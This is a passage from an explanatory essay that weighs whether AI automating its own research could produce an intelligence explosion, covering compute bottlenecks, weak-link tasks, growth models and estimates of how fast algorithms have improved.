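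A defender of the ceiling can reply that the bottleneck is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, rather than raw compute. The largest runs have grown along with companies' compute, so the number of such experiments has not grown a millionfold. Davidson answers that the number has fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed. However, companies were also adding researchers, which could have made up for a moderate fall even if ρ were −0.4. The historical record is therefore only weak evidence against a low ceiling set by large experiments, though it is strong evidence against one set by raw compute.

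### Cheaper experiments

Davidson also argues that compute matters only because it is needed to run experiments, and that experiments take less compute as algorithms improve. A company that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. K in the formula would then grow during an explosion even though the number of chips stayed the same.

This works only if researchers can keep learning from models of that capability. If the company uses the efficiency gain to train a more capable leading model, and a useful experiment needs a fixed fraction of that model's compute, the company can run no more experiments than before. Better algorithms have made both the experiments and the leading model more efficient, and the two effects cancel.

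The company could avoid this by holding its leading model at the same capability for a while and using efficiency gains to run more experiments and more copies of its automated researchers. Those researchers would not become more intelligent until the company trained a more capable model.

Researchers could also learn to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. If they could learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size, the company could run a thousand times as many experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and that further research could plausibly improve these methods. But researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever-larger scales, and some algorithms help only in large runs. A one-off thousandfold gain would also raise the limit set by compute without removing it. To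 keep progress accelerating, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever-smaller fractions of a full run.

### Better-chosen experiments

The estimates from economics measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them more skilled. Davidson expects skill to matter a lot in AI research. He cites a survey by Lifland and Kokotajlo that asked eight AI researchers to compare a company where every researcher was as good as the median employee with one where every researcher was as good as the best. Their median guess was that the second company would make progress six times as fast. With ρ at −0.4, this change alone would be enough to reach the ceiling, without any skill beyond what people already have.

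The survey answers are guesses, but the reasoning behind them is sound. Better choices make each experiment more useful, which has the same effect in the formula as running more experiments. If researchers learned ten times as much from each experiment, the ceiling would rise from about 6 to about 57. But this too has a limit, because once every experiment succeeds, a company can go faster only by gaining more from each one.

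In a more extreme thought experiment, which Davidson credits to Greenblatt, an unlimited number of AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, and so carry out experiments with no experimental compute. A strict ceiling therefore can't hold if the number of researchers is unlimited. In practice, AI researchers run on chips, and working through an experiment this way would take far more compute than running it.

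Davidson also points out that a company needs only one way around the bottleneck. It might build better software tools around its models, for example, or find research methods that rely less on large runs. Fixed compute stops an explosion only if every one of these approaches runs into a shortage of compute. But an approach that avoids the shortage must also produce enough progress to sustain an explosion, and nobody has measured how much progress any of them can produce.

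### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ using data on AI companies. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, though not every company appears in every year. They estimated staff numbers, wages, training compute and the rental price of chips.

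Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company has a reason to use more compute per employee. A large shift towards compute suggests that it can easily replace labour, and a small shift suggests that it can't. Assuming that companies choose the cheapest mix of the two, the formula gives an equation that Whitfill and Wu could fit to the data:

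ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and σ is roughly the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

This version gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with a count of near-frontier experiments, meaning trials almost as large as a company's biggest training runs. They calculated this count by dividing research compute by training compute. σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, the inputs are perfect complements, so more labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

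The results differ because raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive because the largest training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on raw compute even though its price fell, which they would do if they were using it in place of labour. They also spent a growing share on near-frontier experiments despite the rising price, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

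Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways.

| Data or method | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the raw-compute estimate of σ is less stable than that. Adjusting compute prices lowers it to 0.89, which makes the inputs mild complements instead of substitutes. An adjustment matters because better algorithms let researchers do more with each hour of chip time, so the price of useful compute has fallen faster than rental prices. A σ of 0.89 would still put the ceiling at more than 300 times today's pace. The estimate for 2020 onwards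 is above one, but its standard error is 0.67, so the true value could easily be below one.

The near-frontier estimate has a more basic weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, so the estimate can't show how companies traded experiments against staff. It depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with prices and training compute.

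The one-third ratio also conflicts with a later Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The wrong ratio would not distort Whitfill and Wu's two estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant. But as they acknowledge, both estimates could be wrong if it changed a lot over time.

Whitfill and Wu see arguments for each version. The data are better for raw compute. But adding training compute to the equation changed σ, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. They have only 27 observations, from four companies, to settle the matter. They also treat all employees as equally skilled, so their results don't directly measure the effect of smarter researchers.

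Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive in September 2026. They say it is still unclear whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow. In principle, a company could find out by randomly varying how much labour and compute its research teams get. That would be expensive, so they suggest running the experiment with AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

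Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, also called for randomised compute budgets and for tests of how well algorithms that succeed in small training runs work in large ones. Testing this at the largest scale would take as much compute as a leading training run, so very few organisations could do it.

### When complements still allow an explosion

Whitfill and Wu also derived the conditions for an explosion. If σ is above one, r has to be above one, as in the simple growth model. If σ is exactly one, r multiplied by the weight on labour has to be above one. If σ is below one, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as research proceeds. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

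The condition for σ below one assumes that efficiency gains increase labour but not experiments. It changes if they also increase the number of useful experiments. The constant-elasticity formula describes how labour and experiments combine at a single moment, so it has to be put inside the growth model to show what happens as discoveries make both more productive. The formula then gives research input, R, from two growing inputs, A^m × K and A^n × L. K and L stay constant because the company adds no chips. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the number of useful experiments by 2^m and cognitive labour by 2^n.

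If experiments and labour grow at the same rate, neither becomes scarcer relative to the other, so it doesn't matter how well one can replace the other. When m and n are both 1, doubling efficiency doubles R whatever the value of ρ. Progress then accelerates if r is above one, whether experiments and labour are perfect complements or perfect substitutes.

If labour and experiments grow at different rates and ρ is negative, the slower-growing one eventually limits how fast research progresses. The table shows the r needed for lasting acceleration, where r is the combined returns to labour and experiments.

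| Each doubling of efficiency multiplies labour by | And experiments by | r needed if ρ = 0, with equal weights | r needed if ρ is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (no change) | above 2 | None is high enough while ideas get harder to find |
| 2 | 1.4 | above 1.33 | above 2 |
| 2 | 2 | above 1 | above 1 |
| 4 | 2 | above 0.67 | above 1 |

The last row covers the possibility that more efficient training produces smarter researchers as well as more of them. Greenblatt's adjustment for this doubled his estimate of r. If ρ is negative, the adjustment doesn't permanently change the threshold, because experiments still limit research, but it could make the initial jump larger.

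Moving chips between uses makes little difference to these conditions. As AI researchers needed less compute to run, a company could use more of its chips for experiments. If half its chips were already running experiments, this could at most double the number doing so. Tadepalli leaves the question of how a company would divide its compute among all its uses to future research.

Nobody has measured m or n. They need not be equal, because experiments consist largely of training models, while using automated researchers means running trained ones, and the efficiency of training and running can improve at different speeds. The value of m also depends on how the company uses its gains. If experiments must keep pace with the leading model and the company uses every gain to make that model more capable, m is zero and no explosion can last while ρ is negative. If the company holds the model's capability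 constant, m could be close to 1, and complementary inputs would no longer rule out an explosion.

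## The view that the outcome turns on the research AI cannot yet do

Reliance on human researchers could hold back progress, just as a shortage of experiments could. The simplest growth model assumes that AI does all the research, but AI may do most of it for years before it can do the rest. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices at great speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

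Suppose a research project takes ten days: nine for writing code and analysing results, and one for deciding what to try. If AI did the nine days' work instantly, the project would take one day, a tenfold speedup. Making the AI a thousand times better at coding would not make the project any faster. Economists call the remaining task a "weak link" and the slowdown it causes the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. As some tasks become almost free, the slow ones take up nearly all of the time and cost.

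### Why many economists expect a slow acceleration

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this argument to the whole US economy. It models production as a set of interdependent tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, so unlimited output from some tasks adds little to the total. Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, and making it infinitely productive would raise total output by less than 1%. Half of all labour accounts for about a third of the economy, and making that labour infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth.

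The long-run outcome depends on whether people always have to do some of the work. If machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but can never do the other 5%, output rises about 3.6-fold. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines can eventually do every task, growth becomes explosive.

Even then, the explosion could be a long way off. When Jones and Tonetti assume that automation continues as it has across American business, economic growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. For the first 75 years of the simulation, growth follows almost the same path whether or not machines ever take over the last tasks. When they assume that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, incomes become infinite by about 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

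*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay by Dominic Coey, names weak links as the main reason economists expect so much less from AI than people in the industry do. But the economists' predicted dates don't apply to AI research, which happens mostly on computers, while the whole economy includes work like rewiring buildings and caring for people with dementia. The dates also rest on weak data, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in the past, and when. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but that minimum falls to 0.1 if automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported.

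The argument applies to any set of tasks that depend on one another, including those in AI research. On this argument, the outcome depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. Their model covers the whole economy and lets higher output fund more research, so it doesn't show how fast automation would have to spread to produce an explosion on fixed compute.

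### Capability and efficiency

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, worked out that speed in October 2026. He objects to the standard growth model because it lets enough weak researchers replace a strong one. That would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides research into tasks and tracks two kinds of AI progress.

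Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks, and how well, per unit of inference compute. (This differs from algorithmic efficiency, which measures savings in training compute.) A model that writes better code with the same inference compute has become more efficient, but it has gained capability only if it can do a task that previously needed a person.

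Neither kind of progress is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster while people do the others at the same speed as before. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research effort can't exceed

human researchers × (1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. At σ = 0, no task can make up for another. If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, the company can put all its researchers on that tenth, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people and research goes ten times as fast. At higher values, plentiful AI work partly makes up for scarce human work, and the ceiling on this speedup rises steeply. Tadepalli's main estimate uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of the economy.

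| Share of tasks left to people | Maximum research effort if σ = 0 | If σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 5.9 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 27 times | 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 720 times | 130,000 times |

If capability alone improves, the company runs short of AI labour instead. Suppose its chips can do the work of 2,000 researchers and it employs 1,000 people. Even if AI learned to do every task, the company would have at most the equivalent of 3,000 researchers, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks. Ideas would keep getting harder to find while the workforce stayed the same size, so progress would slow.

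The model uses the growth equation from earlier, except that A now stands for the general level of AI technology. A 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the share of tasks left to people by μ% (mu). Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these are true:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns are the usual r, applied to the compute needed to run models. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling on research effort doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. The lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up or slows down in the long run.

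In this model, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If some tasks always needed people, as in Jones and Tonetti's pessimistic case, acceleration would eventually stop, but research effort could still grow a great deal first. With 1% of tasks permanently left to people, it could grow 130,000-fold before reaching its ceiling if σ is 0.61, but only 100-fold if σ is zero.

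### From time horizons to a share of tasks

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has taken over each one, but it has released only overall shares. Tadepalli therefore estimates capability from time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on mostly software and research tasks.

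He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. The share of work left to people is then the share of all working hours that goes into tasks longer than the horizon. To find out how that share falls as the horizon grows, he fits a curve called a Pareto distribution to the lengths of METR's tasks. On this curve, the share left to people is proportional to

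(time horizon)^(−k)

He estimates that k is 1.31. Since 2^(−1.31) is about 0.4, each doubling of the horizon leaves people with about 40% of the work they had before. If people were doing half of the work, they would do about 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and 3% after three.

Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, but some of that growth came from larger training runs. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better algorithms. At that share, a doubling from algorithms alone would take about 285 days.

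The 60% figure is based on very few long tasks. Tadepalli started with 96 tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, but fitted the curve only to the 15 that took longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours. When he included every task over one hour, k fell to 0.52, so each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work.

METR also chose these tasks to test AI models, so their lengths may not reflect how AI researchers spend their time. Compared with real work, the tasks have clearer goals, need less outside context and come with automatic scoring. None of them resembles a project that takes months and is hard to judge even at the end, though people seem likely to keep doing that kind of work longest.

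How much this matters depends on σ. The table gives the capability returns for different values of k and σ, with Tadepalli's other central estimates unchanged.

| Remaining work automated by each doubling of the horizon | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (k = 1.31) | 1.35 | 1.93 | 3.45 |
| 30% (k = 0.52) | 0.54 | 0.77 | 1.38 |

With k at 1.31, capability returns stay above one even if no task can substitute for another. Weak links would stop the acceleration only if tasks were poor substitutes for one another and AI took over long tasks much more slowly than Tadepalli's main estimate implies. With k at 0.52, Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 for substitutability would be low enough to stop it.

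### Why efficiency is the tighter limit

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, based on a weighted average of four published estimates that differ widely. He gives half the weight to an estimate of how fast the cost of running models has fallen, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of 2.5 by the logarithm of 2.4 gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Each doubling of research input therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep up.

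To allow for the uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each time drawing every input at random from a range that covers the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations. In 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but efficiency grew too slowly. The reverse happened in only 7%, and both fell short in another 7%. The median for capability returns was only 2.01 in the simulations, so capability is more likely to fall short than the central estimate of 3.45 suggests. The ranges for k and σ extend further below their central values than above them.

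The 49% is the share of simulations that met both conditions, not the probability of an explosion, so it depends on the input ranges Tadepalli chose. He concludes only that an explosion is "plausible but uncertain". He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, which doesn't depend on whether either figure is above one.

Because the model leaves out experimental compute, it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop automated researchers. The omission also affects the estimate of efficiency returns, because some of the companies' efficiency gains probably came from fast-growing experimental compute, not only from more staff. Tadepalli gives an alternative measure of research input that includes experimental compute and grows about 3.2-fold a year. Using it lowers the central estimate from 1.07 to 0.80, even before accounting for the fact that experimental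 compute would stop growing.

The growth rates also come from different periods. The staff figures start in late 2022, whereas the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. The model also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task. It therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which plays a large part in the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

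### What a point of capability is worth

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the feedback loop without listing tasks. In their loop, better algorithms lead to more capable models, which increase research effort, which improves algorithms further. For each step they use an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The product of the elasticities is the strength of the whole loop, and progress accelerates if it is above one.

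Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Judging from past models, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling efficiency would add the same. They also assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, because both appear to have roughly tripled each year.

The loop can therefore sustain itself if 4.5 extra points of capability are enough to double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

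The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time found no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

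Even 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers don't speed up research in proportion, since research also needs experiments. The calculation also combines figures for different models, because the survey appeared in a report on Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the early ones. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. Each of the first 12 would then have added about 6%, and each of the last four about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is probably rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

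The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on efficiency tripling each year, but Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of tenfold growth when every stage of development is included. If efficiency grew tenfold while research input still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. However, their figure for research input leaves out the recent surge in compute for AI coding, and including it would raise the threshold.

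Their paper also allows a rough check that doesn't use surveys. Older estimates of how well a better model can replace extra copies imply that one point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies. But AI does only part of the research, and Cunningham and colleagues approximate that part by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. If one point is worth 30% more copies, that share would have to be about half for one point to add 15% to research effort. If it is worth 15% more copies, even a share of 100% would fall slightly short. No company has published this share, and the older estimates predate today's models.

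Both versions of the calculation leave out the fact that better algorithms let a company run more copies of an AI on the same chips. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show that this could make progress accelerate even if gains in capability were not enough. They think the effect is weak now, because AI agents in one optimisation test soon stopped benefiting from extra spending. Tadepalli treats the growing number of copies as essential in his model, which is partly why he puts the loop so much closer to its threshold.

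### Acceleration in AI research alone

The feedback loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call this narrow capability, as opposed to the broad capability that makes AI useful in the rest of the economy. Algorithms could therefore improve at an accelerating pace while AI improved much more slowly at, say, managing a business.

Suppose efficiency doubles in six months, then in three, then in one and a half. If every doubling adds the same amount to broad capability, broad capability accelerates too. But if each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, broad capability improves at a constant pace. This could happen if most practical skills depended on data that better algorithms couldn't replace.

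Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to extend to other work that a computer can check easily, such as mathematics and software. But the acceleration could become broad if an AI working only to improve its benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

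### Growth spurts

AI will probably also speed up some parts of AI research much more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the compute that process uses cuts the total by a quarter, and halving it again cuts the original total by another eighth. However often AI repeats this, the total can't fall below half of the original, because the other process still uses as much compute as before. Efficiency would rise quickly at first and then level off at twice its original value.

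Progress could also stall because the part that AI improves is already close to its limit. Kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, are one example. If a company's kernels run at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double their speed.

Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of models, where checking an idea can require a large training run. A growth spurt could temporarily meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, so a few months of rising growth rates would not show that an explosion had begun. The evidence would be stronger if AI were also improving areas where checking results takes a lot of compute.

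### The data that companies could publish

AI companies have, or could collect, many of the missing figures. Chan and colleagues make visibility into the automation of AI research their first policy priority, and Cunningham and colleagues list measurements they think companies could share.

| Data | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Outsiders need it to calculate how fast algorithms are improving |
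| Efficiency gains in training runs of different sizes | They would show whether progress could continue if training runs stopped growing |
| Yearly spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers | It would show how fast research input is growing and how much AI contributes |
| Researchers and engineers, counted separately and by seniority | Total headcount includes many people who do no research |
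| Share of technical advances that AI produced | It measures AI's contribution more directly than surveys do |
| Performance of AI working alone on real training problems | Benchmark problems may be easier or tidier than the real ones |

Besides costs, spending figures would show how much each input adds to research, because a company that gets the most from its budget spends on each input in proportion to its contribution. If 20% of its spending went on running AI researchers, for example, having 1% more of them would raise research effort by about 0.2%. Even if the company misjudged its needs, the figures would show how useful its managers believe AI to be.

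Tadepalli thinks the most useful thing to know is how quickly the cost of running a leading model at a fixed level of performance is falling. He calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his two conditions hold, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Both conditions held in 85% of the simulations in the fifth where the rate was fastest, and in none of those in the fifth where it was slowest. The public estimate he relies on most comes from a small set of openly available models, and the rate may be different inside the leading companies.

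Applying the 15% threshold requires knowing how much each improvement in AI raises productivity. Most surveys measure how much faster people work with AI than without it, which is little guide to the value of the next model. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial instead. For instance, a company could give a new model to randomly chosen research teams a few weeks before the others and compare how much progress they make.

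## How fast algorithms have improved, and how much of that needed larger training runs

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion usually start from the pace at which people have improved algorithms, which many analysts put at roughly threefold a year. Researchers measured that pace over a decade when training runs also grew four- to fivefold a year. If some of the improvement depended on larger runs, a company with fixed compute would start from a slower pace than the forecasts assume.

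### What growth in compute does not explain

Researchers have to infer gains in algorithmic efficiency by comparing the training compute and performance of models from different years. They estimate how much of the improvement larger training runs alone would have produced and attribute the rest to better algorithms, though the rest also includes anything else that improved, such as the training data.

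Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and compared how accurately each one predicted the next word in standard collections of text. The measure of this is called the loss, and it falls as predictions improve. They then fitted a formula of this kind:

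loss = a ÷ (effective model size)^α + b ÷ (effective data)^β

Effective model size is the model's actual size multiplied by a factor that grows at a steady yearly rate, and effective data is defined the same way. The fit gives both growth rates. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times data, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), so algorithms became about 2.7 times as efficient each year (1.8 to 6.3 times). If this trend held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient over that period. The compute used in training grew about a millionfold over the same years.

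Ho and colleagues warned against relying on the 22,000 figure. No pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold, and they suspected that some recent inventions help little in small training runs. Their data could hardly settle this, because algorithms had improved while compute was growing. Formulas in which the benefit of scale changed over time fitted the data almost as well as the one they chose.

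### Why the estimates range so widely

Progress in image recognition looks slower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Efficiency doubled every 16 months, growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year. A later statistical study by Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed halved every nine months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

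Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied the cost of running models rather than training them. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. To exclude the effect of competition on prices, they kept only models that anyone can download. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, better algorithms accounted for about a threefold fall a year. Tadepalli, who uses this estimate in his model, gives it a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

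Other researchers have tried to measure progress across the whole training process, including post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put results from 38 benchmarks on a single scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their main approach gives about 6× a year, and two alternatives give about 10× and 20×. The highest estimates, 16× to 60× a year, come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

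| Estimate | What stays fixed in the comparison | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Accuracy at recognising images | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss in predicting text | 2.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, on prices | Benchmark score, counting the cost of running the model | 3 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of task the model can complete | 3.5 times |
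| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark score | 6 to 20 times |
| MIRI | Combined benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

Anson Ho, who led both Ho studies, reviewed this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is that algorithms improve about tenfold a year across all of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times, though he says this guess might change from day to day.

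Some of the spread in estimates comes from what each study counts. The 2024 study left out post-training, where the move to reasoning models alone cut the compute needed about tenfold on some benchmarks. A study that includes such gains will find faster progress, but its estimate will rest on weaker data because developers publish little about how much compute they use for post-training.

Small samples add to the problem. Analysts often pick a level of capability and draw a line through the models that reached it with the least compute so far, but only a few models may fall on each line. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

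The formula in the 2024 study avoids this but assumes that every developer had equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction. According to Epoch AI, correcting it might make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

The highest estimates, 16 to 60 times a year, measure how quickly models that use little compute catch up with those that use much more. Some of that speed comes from distillation, or training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation helps a company run more copies of an AI it already has, but it doesn't produce a model better than any before it. These estimates are therefore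 a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve on fixed compute.

### Rebuilding the gains one change at a time

Even a tenfold efficiency gain each year is hard to reconcile with how little the models have changed. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. Both are transformers, and Ho doubts that the differences between them could explain so large a gain.

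In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold total gain from the 2024 study. They first built a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version (ablation). Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Component | What it does | Saving in compute |
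|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 times |
| Adam-type optimiser instead of simple gradient descent | Decides how to adjust the model after each batch of data | 1.67 times |
| Rotary position encoding | Keeps track of word order | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU activation | Transforms signals within each layer | 1.17 times |
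| Newer learning-rate schedule | Sets how large the adjustments are over time | Less than 1.05 times |

The savings also overlapped. When the researchers reversed four of the changes together, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, but multiplying the losses from reversing each change separately gave a predicted factor of 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much the modern engine had contributed.

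They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which many language models used before the transformer appeared in 2017. At this small size, all the changes they tested, including the transformer, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the factor of 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate savings.

Other research suggested a further twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the model for each word), up to threefold from better data, and about 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into pieces. Combined with the earlier gains, these came to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

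### The transformer's growing advantage

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the missing gains appear only in larger runs. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and transformers without the later improvements at a range of sizes. For each design, the loss above a floor of 1.9 fell along a simple curve:

loss − 1.9 = constant × (training compute)^(−α)

A larger α means extra compute helps more. α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the older one. These values are close enough that the improvements made since 2017 save roughly the same share of compute in runs of any size. For the LSTM, α was only 0.067.

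Small differences in α have large effects over a wide range of compute. When a transformer's training compute rises tenfold, an LSTM's must rise about 24-fold to match the transformer's improvement, because 10^(0.093/0.067) is about 24. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its training compute.

The paper identifies one other improvement that depends on scale, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published a rule that, with ten times the compute, made the model about 5.4 times as large but gave it only 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind's 2022 rule, called Chinchilla scaling, increases both by about the same factor. The two rules give similar results in runs of the size OpenAI had tested but diverge in larger ones. By 2023, switching to DeepMind's rule gave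 about a 3.7-fold improvement.

| Size of training run, in arithmetic operations | LSTM compute needed to match the transformer |
|---|---|
| About 10^15 | 7.9 times as much |
| About 3 × 10^16 | 29 times |
| Typical of 2017 | 77 times |
| Typical of 2023 (about 10^22) | 352 times, or about 1,300 with the Chinchilla correction |

The 2023 row leaves out the transformer improvements that work equally well at any size. Including these and the mixture-of-experts design multiplies the efficiency gain by another 2.6, to about 3,360. That is 11.7 doublings, of which 10.4, or 88%, come from the two scale-dependent changes. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain the researchers wanted to explain. They suggest that better data, many small innovations or errors in their own curves could account for the difference.

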